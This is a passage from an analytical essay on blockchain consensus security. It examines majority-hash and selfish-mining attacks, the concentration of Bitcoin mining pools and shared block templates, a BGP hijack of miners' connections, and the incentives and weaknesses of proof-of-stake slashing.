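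This defense also depends on the price collapsing after an attack, and it often hasn't. Moroz and colleagues note that Bitcoin Gold fell after the attack of May 2018 but rose after the one in January 2020, while Litecoin Cash, another small coin, stayed fairly stable after six double-spends in July 2019. The reaction might be stronger for a larger and better-known coin, but its holders would not find it very reassuring that the coin is safe only because an attack would ruin it.

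### Can victims fight back?

Moroz and colleagues accept that a single attack can be cheap, but argue that Budish leaves out the victim's response. An exchange can rent hash power on the same market and extend the original chain until it is ahead again, which restores the deposit.

Suppose the disputed coins are worth $10,000, and each reorganization costs $2,000 and lowers their value by $1,000. After eight reorganizations the coins are worth only $2,000, so the attacker has nothing to gain from a ninth. The exchange would keep reorganizing the chain for longer, because losing would also do, say, $1,500 of damage to its reputation. Even if the attacker went ahead with the ninth and the coins fell to $1,000, the exchange would pay $2,000 to get them back, since a net loss of $1,000 is better than a loss of $1,500. An attacker who foresees that the exchange will reverse every reorganization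 never starts.

The result holds only if each further attack gains less than the last, either because the coin falls in value or because hash power becomes more expensive. Moroz and colleagues also assume a single victim, and acknowledge that an attacker who robs several exchanges at once may have more at stake than any of them and would then hold out longer. An exchange must also prepare its software to respond automatically as soon as a deep reorganization appears.

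The eight reorganizations of Bitcoin Gold in February 2020 appear to form three fights, one with four reorganizations and two with two each. In each fight, somebody reversed a payment and somebody else apparently restored it. Nobody has identified the participants, so we can only infer that the victims were the ones who fought back. The threat of retaliation did not prevent the much larger thefts from OKEx and Bitfinex six months later.

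The law is another deterrent, since most exchanges require customers to prove their identity and could take a thief to court. Budish would not count this in favor of proof of work, which Nakamoto designed to function without courts or governments.

### Qubic's claim to a majority of Monero

In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed for privacy. Qubic attracted miners with bonuses, which it paid for by selling the Monero they mined. It didn't rent hash power by the hour. Several media outlets repeated the claim of a majority.

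Lee and Kim checked it by working out who had mined each block. Monero makes this difficult, because each reward goes to a one-time address that outsiders cannot link to its owner. They combined several kinds of evidence:

- blocks from their own computer and from public ones on the Monero network, including blocks that had dropped out of the chain;
- a recognizable pattern that Qubic's software left in one field of its blocks;
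- records that Monero users had made of traffic on Qubic's network;
- keys that Qubic published after each week, which reveal the rewards it had received.

Lee and Kim first attributed 13,000 blocks to Qubic based on the pattern, and 12,989 of these were also in the Monero users' records. Their final count was 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, an average share of 23.38% over about eleven weeks.

Qubic's hourly share came close to half or exceeded it in a few short intervals. It never reached 51% over a full day or week, so the reports of a sustained majority were wrong. An hour contains only about 30 Monero blocks, so hourly shares vary widely by chance. A miner with a steady 35% of the hash power would find more than half of the blocks in about 3% of hours.

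Qubic disrupted the chain without a majority. Outside its active periods, discarded branches were almost always one block long. While it was withholding blocks, longer ones became more common, so a payment with two or three blocks on top of it was less secure than usual.

The campaign also earned less than honest mining would have. In the ten periods when Qubic was clearly mining selfishly, it averaged 28.33% of the hash power, and its blocks reached other miners so late that it won almost none of their support in a tie. Under those conditions, selfish mining earns more than honest mining only with over one third of the hash power. Qubic also accidentally wasted some work by mining two competing blocks on the same predecessor at eleven or more heights.

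Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic got an easier puzzle without waiting weeks. The lower difficulty after its selfish-mining periods brought it about 460 extra blocks. Even so, over those periods and the gaps that followed, Qubic ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

Monero users reconstructed some of Qubic's secret blocks from its network traffic and tried to publish them early, which would have spoiled its lead. Qubic first encrypted the traffic and then left the transactions out of the data it shared with its miners, so that outsiders could no longer rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication had affected Qubic's income.

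### Profits from outside the coin

An attacker who profits elsewhere may not care about losing 4% of the mining rewards. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) described a *Goldfinger attack*, in which the attacker benefits from weakening a currency. It is named after the James Bond villain who plans to contaminate the gold in Fort Knox so that his own becomes more valuable.

An attacker can profit by selling a coin short, which means selling borrowed coins and buying them back after the price falls. Suppose an attacker shorts $100 million of bitcoin, then rewrites six blocks, causing the price to drop by 10%. The attacker's block rewards lose $150,000 in value, but the short sale brings in $10 million. Moroz and colleagues warn that a miner could legitimately hold such a position as insurance against a fall in price, and that a large enough one would give even an owner of specialized machines a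 reason to attack.

Sabotage undermines the argument that a collapse in price would deter attacks on Bitcoin. The prospect deters someone who wants to steal coins, but a saboteur wants the price to collapse. The saboteur's possible gain *V* also doesn't depend on how much an exchange will accept as a deposit. Waiting for more blocks doesn't help, because the saboteur isn't trying to cheat anyone who is waiting.

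Qubic's motives may have been partly of this kind. It spent some of its income buying back its own token, and presented the campaign as a demonstration of its power. If it hoped to ruin Monero, it failed, since Monero's price fell by only 1.0% between August 1 and October 17, 2025, while Qubic's own token lost 43.2%. Lee and Kim suggest that the attention itself may have had some value to Qubic, but we can't confirm or rule this out from prices alone.

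### Defenses and the trust they add

The simplest defense is to wait longer, which requires no new trusted party and can be adopted by each exchange alone. But the cost of an attack rises only in proportion to the wait, and attackers can adapt, as Binance's experience with Bitcoin Gold showed. Users of a small coin are also unlikely to accept a delay of weeks.

Developers can instead fix a *checkpoint*, a block that their software will not let any other chain replace. Bitcoin Gold's developers did this in July 2020 when they noticed that somebody was mining a secret branch. According to The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020), they privately sent mining pools and exchanges new software with a checkpoint at the last block before the attack. The attacker had been mining for almost ten days and had more than 1,300 blocks. When the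 attacker published them on July 10, the new software rejected them.

The checkpoint prevented a double-spend of about $75,000, but a small group of developers had decided which chain was real and told selected companies first. Anyone still running the old software would have followed whichever chain had more work. The same developers could have used a checkpoint to make a false chain permanent, so users had to trust their honesty and their judgment about which miner was the attacker.

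Ethereum Classic chose a rule that needs no such decision. Isaac (2020), in *ECIP 1100*, proposed that the longer ago two chains split, the more extra work a competing chain should need before computers switch to it. A branch kept secret for twelve hours would have to be far ahead of the public chain, which makes renting the computing power to build it much more expensive.

The rule can split the network because computers may not all have seen the same chain first. An attacker might time the release of the new branch so that some computers accept it and others reject it. A computer that was offline during the attack cannot tell which chain appeared first, so its owner has to rely on somebody who was watching. Isaac (2020), in *Core Devs Presentation*, described the risk of a split as negligible if the "honest majority" adopted the rule, so the defense against a dishonest majority of hash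 power still depended on most of the people who ran the software being honest.

Three years later, *ECIP 1110* (Isaac, 2023) proposed switching the rule off, citing a small chance of catastrophic failure through a deliberate split. The danger the rule was meant to counter had also receded. Ethereum had given up proof of work in September 2022, and many of its miners had left the market, shrinking the total hash power for the algorithm by about four fifths. By Isaac's rough estimate, Ethereum Classic now had about 85% of what remained. Outside machines no longer had enough hash power to overpower its own miners, although an attacker could still try to rent some of those miners' machines.

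## Mining pools: how many separate decision-makers there are

The attackers of Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold had to rent enough hash power to gain a majority. On Bitcoin, a few mining pools already direct most of the hash power, and each pool combines the machines of many owners. The number of people who would have to conspire therefore depends on how many pools there are and whether pools with different names are run independently.

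### Why miners join a pool

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, a data page by the pool company Luxor, put Bitcoin's hash power at about 960 exahashes per second (EH/s) in early October 2026. An exahash is a billion billion attempts at the puzzle. A miner with a handful of modern machines might manage 0.001 EH/s, and would find about one block in 960,000. At one block every ten minutes, that miner would wait a little over 18 years on average to find a block.

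The block would then bring in about $270,000 at October's prices. That averages $41 a day over 18 years, which matches the income that Hashrate Index gives for this much hash power. But the miner has a 76% chance of finding no block in the first five years and must pay for electricity every month.

A pool with a fifth of the hash power finds about 29 blocks a day and can pay its members daily. It measures their work by having them send in near-misses, hashes with fewer leading zeros than Bitcoin requires. A member who finds a real block can't keep the reward, because the block already contains the pool's payment address and changing the address would change the hash.

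Many pools pay a fixed rate for each near-miss even when they find no blocks, so the operator bears the risk of bad luck. The number of blocks a pool finds each month typically varies by about 3% if it has 21% of the hash power, and by about 14% if it has 1.2%. A small pool that promises fixed payments therefore needs large reserves, or a bigger partner to take over the risk.

### What the operator decides

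The pool operator normally builds the *block template*, which lists the payments in the next block and their order. Members receive *jobs*, which contain only what their machines need to start hashing. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) explains that a job contains a few fingerprints of the payments but not the payments themselves. A member can't tell from a job whether the pool is censoring somebody.

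The operator also chooses which branch to extend when the chain forks. *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks* (b10c, 2024) describes three forks where AntPool, the pool of the machine manufacturer Bitmain, started on its own block and then moved its members to a competitor's. This went against AntPool's interest, because a pool that extends its own block can earn two rewards. b10c suspects that AntPool left its software on the default setting, which follows whichever block it validates first. All the machines connected to the pool switched branches without their owners deciding to.

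The owners still control their machines and can switch them to another pool by changing a setting. But a pool operator can attack with other people's machines, and those people would bear most of the loss. This weakens the deterrent that Budish saw in specialized machines. The deterrent is stronger for AntPool, because Bitmain would lose sales, and for MARA Pool, which is private.

### GHash.io, 2014

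In June 2014, a pool called GHash.io held more than half of Bitcoin's hash power for several hours. The exchange CEX.IO ran the pool and charged no fee. The pool's share had reached about 40% in January. Some miners left, and the operator promised to avoid a majority, but the share grew back within months.

There is no sign that the operator used its majority in June to reverse or censor payments. But in 2013 somebody had used the pool's hash power to cheat BetCoin Dice, a gambling site that accepted payments before they appeared in a block.

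After the June episode, the mining company BitFury withdrew some of its machines from the pool, and the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced that he had sold half of his bitcoins. The price fell from about $650 to below $600 within days and recovered by early July. The pool may not have caused the fall, because in the same week the US government announced an auction of almost 30,000 bitcoins seized from the online drug market Silk Road. In July the operator pledged to keep the pool's share below 40%, and the share declined.

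So miners responded twice, but the effect of the first response faded in five months. They could also see how many blocks GHash.io was mining, because its blocks were recognizable.

### Counting pools by name

Most pools put a short tag with their name in each block they find. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) used these tags and the pools' payment addresses to measure their shares over time. In April 2025, the US pool Foundry had 30% and AntPool had 19%, and b10c put their combined share at just over half. The last row of the table counts AntPool and several smaller pools as one.

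| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| 2023 to early 2025, AntPool group as one | 60–70% | 96–99% |

Bitcoin mining was less concentrated in May 2017 than at any other time since pools took over. By 2025, six producers made the templates for more than 95% of blocks.

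### How matching templates exposed relayed work

The grouping in the last row rests mainly on a comparison of jobs. Pools send jobs to anyone who connects, so an outsider can collect them without mining. b10c's method had four steps:

1. Connect to 24 pools and pool configurations, and record their jobs. Between June 1 and September 12, 2024, this produced 690,000 jobs.
2. Take the list of fingerprints from each job, usually 12 or 13 of them. The first stands for one payment, the second for two, the third for four and so on, so the last can cover about half of the block.
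3. Every five minutes, compare the latest jobs of each pair of pools, position by position.
4. Weight each match by the number of payments it can cover. If the first seven of ten fingerprints match, the score is only 12.5%, because the last three cover most of the block.

A fingerprint changes if even one payment is different or in a different place. Each computer receives new payments at slightly different times, so two pools that were probably running ordinary, unmodified software scored 1%. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%. For more than three months, these pools had picked thousands of the same payments and put them in the same order.

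The most likely explanation is that the smaller pools relay AntPool's jobs, replacing AntPool's name and payment address with their own, so that the finished block looks like the smaller pool's work. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* points out that nobody can detect this from the blockchain alone.

Other links were weaker. Braiins scored 89% with Ultimus but only 32% with AntPool. b10c suggests that two separate but connected computers, instructed to favor the same payments, could produce such a score.

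The group's estimated size depends on which links count. AntPool, BTC.com and Poolin together found 26.0% of the blocks in the month before b10c's report. All nine pools with some link found 37.6%, more than Foundry's 31.3%. The often-quoted figure of about 40% for 2023 and the first half of 2024 is for the wider group. It is probably somewhat too high for 2023, because b10c counted every member from the start of that year without knowing when each one joined.

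A software fault later provided a second kind of evidence. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) reports four occasions between December 2024 and March 2025 when AntPool and other pools sent out jobs for blocks that would have created too many new coins. On December 6, 2024, when a block could create at most 3.125 bitcoins, AntPool, Binance Pool and Poolin all claimed 3.28460944, while Braiins and Ultimus both claimed 3.28466550. The faulty jobs arrived from all five within about a second. On March 1, 2025, the five pools kept sending such jobs for about 35 seconds, until Foundry found the next block. Any block their members found with those jobs would have been worthless.

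b10c had written in 2024 that a single owner was "not proven", but took the shared fault as confirmation that one entity operated the pools. The evidence for shared job-making software is strong. Common ownership is a further step, and the two slightly different sums suggest at least two sources of jobs. In August 2026, when the pool SpiderPool found two blocks at the same height, the pools in the AntPool group did not all extend the same one, as b10c (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, noticed.

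Shared finances are not a reliable sign of shared templates either. Another observer saw several pools, including AntPool and F2Pool, spend their rewards in a single transaction, yet F2Pool builds its own templates, which resemble no other pool's. The honest-majority assumption depends more on who creates a pool's jobs than on who owns the pool. A pool that forwards AntPool's jobs without checking them adds its hash power to any attack AntPool starts, even if the pool has a different owner and its operators know nothing about the attack.

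### The shares in 2026

In Hashrate Index's figures for two weeks in 2026, the ranking of pools changed but the overall concentration stayed the same. The first week's figures come from the site's May page. The third row combines the smaller pools on mainnet.observer's list of assumed relays.

| Pool | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
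| Pools assumed to relay AntPool's jobs | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| F2Pool | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| MARA Pool | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All others | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Miners produce only about a thousand blocks a week, so luck alone can move a large pool's weekly share by two or three percentage points. If the list of relays is still right, the AntPool group had about 32% of blocks in October and Foundry had 27%, so two decision-makers together had 58%. Six producers again accounted for about 95%.

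Mining looks less concentrated when each named pool is counted separately than when the AntPool group is counted as one. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a mining company's tracker, reported in June 2026 that three pools were needed to exceed half of the hash power. With the AntPool group counted as one, two were enough. The tracker also added up the squares of the pools' percentage shares, a standard measure of market concentration, and got 1,491, just inside the range it labels unconcentrated. Counting the group as one raises the figure to about 2,030, well into the moderate range.

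In early 2026, Foundry mined seven blocks in a row, and two valid blocks by AntPool and ViaBTC dropped out of the chain, according to TokenPost's *Bitcoin Mining Concentration Triggers Rare 2-Block Chain Reorganization*. A pool with 30% of the hash power should mine seven or more blocks in a row about eight times a year by chance, so the run doesn't point to misconduct.

Smaller pools have been closing. SBI Crypto, with about 2.2% of the hash power, announced it would shut its pool at the end of July, and Binance Pool set November 10 as its closing date. Binance Pool's hash power had fallen from about 26 EH/s in December 2025 to 9.2 EH/s in October, and it found just one of about 925 blocks in a week shortly before the deadline, according to 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. According to the report, the closure should favor Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool.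 But if Binance Pool was still relaying AntPool's jobs, a member who moved to AntPool changed only which pool was named on the blocks.

### Letting miners build their own templates

Most miners connect to their pools through Stratum V1, a protocol from 2012. Its successor, Stratum V2, encrypts the connection and lets miners build their own block templates. A pool could then combine its members' income without deciding which payments they confirm.

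On May 7, 2026, seven organizations, including Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool and SpiderPool, joined the working group that promotes Stratum V2, according to Atlas21's *Stratum V2* (2026). Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* put their combined share of hash power at about 75%, which agrees with Hashrate Index's figures for that month. But joining commits a pool to very little. Spark found that only two pools, Braiins and the newcomer DMND, were running Stratum V2 in production by mid-2026. Braiins had 1.2% of the hash power in October, and DMND did not appear on Hashrate Index's list.

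In November, Braiins said the vast majority of Bitcoin's hash power still used the old protocol. Braiins proposed Stratum V2 and has an interest in promoting it, but its account agrees with Spark's. Even miners who adopt Stratum V2 for the encryption may still let the pool build the block templates.

OCEAN already lets its members build templates by another method. Its share grew from less than 1% in April 2025 to 2.9% in October 2026. Members who build their own templates account for at most that 2.9%, because OCEAN also offers ready-made ones.

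### Miners sent to an impostor

In November 2026, an attacker took over miners' hash power by diverting the connection between their machines and their pools. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* lists 19 episodes in Latin America between November 7 and 12, and four more on November 20, mostly in Europe. Each of the November 20 episodes affected 1,050 to 1,600 mining sites for 6 to 49 minutes.

Internet providers tell one another which addresses they can reach, and when two announcements include the same address, routers follow the one that covers fewer addresses. *Биткоин-майнеров обокрали, даже не взламывая их оборудование* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack in which the real route covered 4,096 addresses. The attacker announced a false route for 256 of them, including the pool's server, and some providers accepted it. Miners then connected to the right address but reached the attacker's server.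 Stratum V1 gives miners no way to check whose server they have reached.

The impostor passed on jobs from another large pool to the machines and submitted the results under its own account. The machines kept running at full power, and their screens showed a working connection. Owners could notice the theft only on the real pool's website, where their reported hash power dropped to zero.

CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) concludes that the attack did not threaten the ledger, and the numbers support this. The largest episode diverted 1.9 EH/s, about 0.2% of Bitcoin's total hash rate. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) puts the diverted rewards below $17,000, although Antipov says Braiins did not disclose the losses.

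The weakness could matter more on a larger scale, because an attacker who diverted enough miners could make them work on a secret branch without the consent of their owners or the pool operators. Braiins found similar false routes for addresses that host other large pools' servers, and some of these routes were still visible on November 22, but those addresses also host thousands of unrelated services. Encryption prevents this kind of attack only if the mining machine also verifies the server's identity. Braiins tested seven versions of mining software and found that two common ones accepted invalid certificates.

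### Two pools reverse a miner's blocks

In May 2019, two Bitcoin Cash pools, BTC.top and BTC.com, openly used their combined power to override an unidentified miner. A scheduled rule change had allowed miners to take coins that users had sent by mistake to a type of address that only Bitcoin supported. When the miner tried to collect them, the two pools built a competing branch that sent the coins to their apparent owners instead. This branch overtook the first, which removed two blocks from the ledger.

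The pools' defenders could say that an honest majority is supposed to do this. The miner was taking other people's coins, and the pools earned no obvious profit by stopping the miner. Their intervention is some evidence that large pools want to protect a coin's reputation, as Nakamoto's argument about incentives predicts.

But the miner's blocks were valid, and the pools discarded them because they disapproved of the contents. By the standards of the security proofs, the pools broke the rules. Under the protocol, the coins belonged to whoever claimed them in the longest chain, but the pools decided for themselves who deserved them. Most people would probably agree with the pools in this case, but the next decision might concern a payment that a government wants to block, or a hack where the owner is in dispute. F2Pool's part in repairing Litecoin in 2026 also depended on a pool's judgment.

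The episode therefore weakens the assumption more than it supports it. The two operators showed goodwill once, when they had little to lose by doing the right thing, but they were also able to agree quickly to rewrite the ledger. BTC.com belonged to Bitmain at the time, and in 2024 it was among the pools that relayed AntPool's jobs. The two pools together normally had less than half of Bitcoin Cash's hash power, so luck, extra machines or help from other miners must have made up the difference.

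### Can miners simply leave?

The main reply to worries about pools is that their hash power belongs to their members. If an operator misbehaves, members can switch to another pool within minutes, without turning off their machines. Miners do move, as Binance Pool lost about two thirds of its hash power in ten months, but that doesn't show they would move in time to stop an attack.

Suppose two pool operators with 58% of the hash power secretly build a branch to reverse a payment. The remaining miners need about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average to add six blocks to the public chain. By then the attackers have about eight blocks and can publish their branch. The public chain would be unusually slow meanwhile, but Bitcoin is that slow by chance in about 1% of periods of this length. The attack could be over within hours, whereas GHash.io's share took weeks to fall.

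Outside observers might warn of a secret branch sooner, because each job names the block it builds on, and jobs for a secret branch would name a block that nobody else had seen. In March 2025, the developer of a public monitoring site noticed that faulty jobs from AntPool's group named such a block, and suspected a failed attempt at selfish mining. b10c thinks a bug was more likely. Observers see only the jobs that pools send to their public servers, though, and an operator could give large members different ones.

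Miners who do notice must also care enough to act. A member with a thousandth of a pool's hash power barely reduces the pool's share by leaving, but may have to accept higher fees or less regular payments elsewhere. b10c published the evidence about AntPool's relays in 2024, but AntPool's own share was still 21% in October 2026, slightly higher than in April 2025.

Those who leave need a pool that builds its own templates. *SBI Crypto To Close Bitcoin Mining Pool, Repositioning 2.2% of Hashrate* (Kim, 2026) reports that SBI Crypto suggested three alternatives, without endorsing them, when it announced its closure. Two of the three, Braiins and Luxor, are on the list of pools assumed to relay AntPool's jobs. A miner who chose one of them to avoid the biggest pools may have ended up working on AntPool's templates.

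## Proof of stake: one third, two thirds and the threat of penalties

A miner who helps a pool operator reverse a payment still owns the machines and can move them to another pool the next day. In proof of stake, the protocol holds each validator's deposit and can destroy it if the validator cheats. Supporters therefore claim not only that most participants are honest, but also that cheating costs at least a known sum of money, whoever the participants are.

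At the end of September 2026, Ethereum's validators had staked 43.8 million ether, 35.9% of the supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). The stake had grown, but the number of validators had fallen from nearly 1.1 million to about 881,000 because a software upgrade let operators merge their validators. The number of validators is therefore a poor guide to the number of owners.

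*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of proof of stake. One imitates mining by using a random draw, weighted by stake, to choose who may add the next block. Ouroboros, the protocol family behind the Cardano blockchain, works this way and needs honest participants to hold a majority of the stake. As in Bitcoin, a payment becomes safer as more blocks follow it. But signing a block takes almost no computation, so unless the protocol punishes validators for signing blocks on competing branches, they can sign on every branch and be sure of having signed the one that wins. This is called the *nothing-at-stake* problem.

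Ethereum uses the other kind, in which validators vote to make blocks final and lose money if they vote for contradictory ones.

### Why two contradictory decisions expose a third of the voters

Ethereum's voting rules come from Buterin and Griffith's design, Casper. Validators vote on *checkpoints*, blocks spaced at regular intervals, currently about six and a half minutes on Ethereum. Each vote names an approved checkpoint as its source and a later checkpoint as its target. If validators with two thirds of the stake cast the same vote, the target is approved too. An approved checkpoint becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake vote with it as the source and the next checkpoint as the target.

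A validator must obey two rules:

- It may not cast two different votes with targets at the same height, meaning the same position in the sequence of checkpoints.
- It may not cast a vote that spans another of its votes by starting earlier and ending later.

Validators sign their votes, so two conflicting votes from the same validator prove the offense. Anyone can submit them to the blockchain for a small finder's fee, and the protocol then *slashes* the validator, which means it takes some or all of the deposit. In Buterin and Griffith's design, the validator loses the whole deposit. On Ethereum, the fine grows with the total stake of the validators who commit offenses at about the same time, and reaches the full deposit when they hold a third of all stake.

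Suppose 90 validators have equal deposits, so a checkpoint needs 60 votes. If two conflicting checkpoints at the same height both get 60, the validators have cast 120 votes between them. At least 30 of the 90 must have voted twice, and their signatures identify them.

Thirty attackers can do this only if they split the 60 honest validators, for instance by delaying messages so that half the validators see one branch and half see the other. Each checkpoint then gets 30 honest votes and 30 from the attackers. With 29 attackers, the 61 honest votes and the attackers' 58 add up to 119, one short of the 120 that two checkpoints need.

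The second rule covers conflicting checkpoints at different heights. Suppose one branch has made checkpoint 5 final, so 60 validators voted for the link from 5 to 6. A rival branch can't have approved checkpoints at height 5 or 6 unless at least 30 validators broke the first rule. It must skip both heights with a link such as the one from 4 to 7, which also needs 60 votes. At least 30 validators therefore voted for both links, and the link from 4 to 7 spans the link from 5 to 6.

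Buterin and Griffith call this property *accountable safety*. The one-third limit is the same as in the generals' problem, but here a violation also identifies the culprits. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes the protocol that Ethereum adopted, researchers have checked Casper's proof by computer.

### What a hostile third, half or two thirds can do

Attackers can do a lot of harm without casting contradictory votes:

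| Hostile validators out of 90 | What they can do | Do they break a voting rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Make two conflicting blocks final, if they can keep the honest validators divided | Yes |
| 31 | Prevent any block from becoming final by not voting | No |
| 46 | Choose between branches that are not yet final, and keep chosen payments out | Not necessarily |
| 60 | Make any valid block final without help | Only if they contradict a block that is already final |

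Ethereum validators use the weight of recent votes to choose between branches that are not yet final. A hostile majority can therefore vote against every block that contains a certain payment. Honest validators then follow the majority's branch and help make the censored chain final. As with a majority of hash power, the attackers cannot take other people's coins.

### When a third of the validators disappear

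If more than a third of the validators go offline, the rest can't reach the two thirds needed to finalize further blocks. Buterin and Griffith's remedy is the *inactivity leak*, which gradually drains the deposits of validators that don't vote until the voting validators hold two thirds of the remaining deposits.

If 40 of the 90 validators lose their connection, the other 50 hold 56% of the stake. They reach two thirds of the stake when the absent validators' combined stake has shrunk from 40 deposits to 25, a loss of 37.5% each. On Ethereum the penalties grow over time. A validator absent for *t* voting periods keeps a fraction of about e^(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its deposit, so a loss of 37.5% takes around 18 days.

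The leak restores liveness but weakens safety. If a broken network splits the validators into two groups of 45, each group appears absent on the other's branch. After about three weeks, each has two thirds of the remaining stake on its own branch and can finalize blocks there. This produces two contradictory final ledgers, even though every validator has followed the rules and none can be slashed. Buterin and Griffith advise preferring whichever final checkpoint one saw first, but this doesn't help if the two groups saw different ones first.

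An attacker can also exploit the leak. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) considers attacking validators that vote on a branch only every other period. They lose less stake than honest validators who appear absent from that branch, so their share of the remaining stake grows. Attackers who start with just under one third of the stake can exceed one third this way.

The leak is most dangerous when the majority is honest but wrong. Suppose a software fault leads 55 of the 90 validators onto an invalid branch, while 35 correctly reject it. The 55 hold 61% of the stake, too little to make anything final. But on their branch the leak drains the stake of the 35, and after about 13 days the 55 hold two thirds. On the correct branch, the 35 need at least another week to reach two thirds. The leak, which protects the network from absent validators, therefore favors the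 larger group even when that group is wrong. If 60 or more validators share the fault, the invalid branch can become final within minutes. In 2025, faulty software led most validators on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, onto an invalid branch.

### What the fines are worth

Budish and colleagues call an attack cheap if it leaves the attacker no worse off. Some attacks are expensive only because the coin's price collapses, which also hurts honest holders. Slashing can make an attack expensive even without a collapse by penalizing only the attackers.

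One third of Ethereum's stake is 14.6 million ether, worth about $34 billion at the price of $2,356 per ether that the investment company Bitmine used in late October 2026. The attacker who robbed OKEx by rewriting Ethereum Classic spent about $100,000 net. If the protocol does collect its fines, this difference is a strong argument for proof of stake.

However, Budish and colleagues leave out gains made outside the blockchain, such as the profit from selling a coin short before attacking it. If an attack lowered the price by 10%, the attacker would have to short $340 billion of ether to cover a $34 billion fine, more than all the ether in existence was worth in October. If the price halved, $69 billion would be enough, about a quarter of all ether. An investor would find it very hard to build such a position unnoticed, but a government that wanted to destroy the network would not need to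 make a profit.

Preventing finality costs attackers much less than finalizing contradictory blocks. Attackers with just over a third of the stake can prevent finality for a day by staying silent, and would lose only about 0.15% of their deposits, or $52 million, to the leak. To prevent it for a week, they would need to start with about 35% of the stake and would lose 7% of their deposits, about $2.6 billion. They would still keep most of their money, so the $34 billion protects against contradictory final blocks but not against an interruption.

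### When the offenders control the court

A fine takes effect only when a block containing the evidence becomes final, and the validators who make blocks final may be the offenders. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, use this to challenge the usual argument for slashing. According to that argument, validators won't look for accomplices because they would have to sign contradictory blocks first and risk their deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang show how they could find each other at no risk:

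1. A program on the blockchain invites validators to register their willingness to attack. Registering isn't a contradictory vote, so it breaks no rule.
2. After a deadline, the program adds up the stake of those who registered.
3. If they have too little, nothing happens and nobody loses money.
4. If they have enough to make any two conflicting blocks final and to control which transactions enter the chain, they attack. They then keep the evidence out of the ledger until they have withdrawn their deposits.

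With 90 validators, the attackers need 60, because they must reach the quorum on both branches without help. A profit-seeking validator does better by joining if the others do, even if the gain from the attack is tiny compared with the deposits. To deter members from betraying the group for the finder's fee, each first puts down a further sum that it loses if anyone in the group is slashed. In another version, validators register anonymously, so the protocol could not punish them for registering without risking punishing honest validators.

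Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized. It ignores the fall in the coin's price, which could cost attackers with two thirds of the stake far more than they gain. It also assumes that nobody outside the protocol intervenes. But it shows that fines are least reliable against the largest coalitions. The remaining validators can make the evidence final if 30 of the 90 attack, but not if 60 do.

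Slow withdrawals give other people time to react. 21Shares' *Ethereum staking hits a record high, creates a hidden exit risk* (2026) describes an earlier episode in which owners unstaked about 1.6 million ether in a short period and the wait to leave rose to nearly 50 days. A proposal under consideration in October 2026 would let owners withdraw their stake faster. That would suit honest owners but shorten the time in which deposits can be fined.

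### Old keys

Validators who have left can still sign with their old keys. Suppose 60 of the original 90 validators withdraw their deposits and later sell those keys. The buyer can sign an alternative history that starts when those 60 held two thirds of the stake. The signatures are valid, and the 60 validators have no deposits left to slash. This is called a *long-range attack*.

Buterin and Griffith's defense is a rule that computers never reverse a checkpoint they have accepted as final. Their design also locks deposits for about four months after a validator leaves, and expects every user to connect once every month or two. A computer that connects that often ignores the false history. A new one, or one that has been offline for a year, receives two histories with valid signatures and can't tell from the signatures which is real, so its owner must get a recent checkpoint from a source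 they trust. In Bitcoin, a newcomer can compare the work behind the two chains, and faking years of work is expensive.

### Recovery depends on people

If attackers control the voting, Buterin and Griffith expect honest validators to start a *minority fork*, a competing chain that leaves the attackers out. They assume validators can recognize obvious misconduct and the market will prefer the honest chain. They call the exact method of recovery an open problem. Chung and Liu-Zhang also think such outside intervention may be the only effective remedy.

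Ethereum's security against attackers who control two thirds of the stake therefore depends on exchanges, developers and users agreeing on which chain to follow. They might agree quickly after an obvious theft. Censorship is harder to judge, because a validator that leaves out a payment may be obeying the law in its own country. If these groups can agree to destroy an attacker's deposit, they could also agree to destroy the deposit of someone who is merely unpopular.

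Steem, a blockchain for social media that was much smaller than Ethereum, was taken over in March 2020. Its coin holders elected 20 main block producers, with votes weighted by stake. After the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company Steemit and its large holding of coins, the block producers froze those coins because they feared he would use them to take control. The exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex then staked their customers' coins and voted with Sun to replace the producers. The new producers lifted the freeze. Binance later said it had thought the request was for a routine upgrade.

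Sun's opponents copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out the coins of Sun's company. A minority fork can therefore work, but this one left two communities and two coins. Both sides claimed to be defending the chain, and Sun's supporters could point out that the old producers had frozen coins he had paid for.

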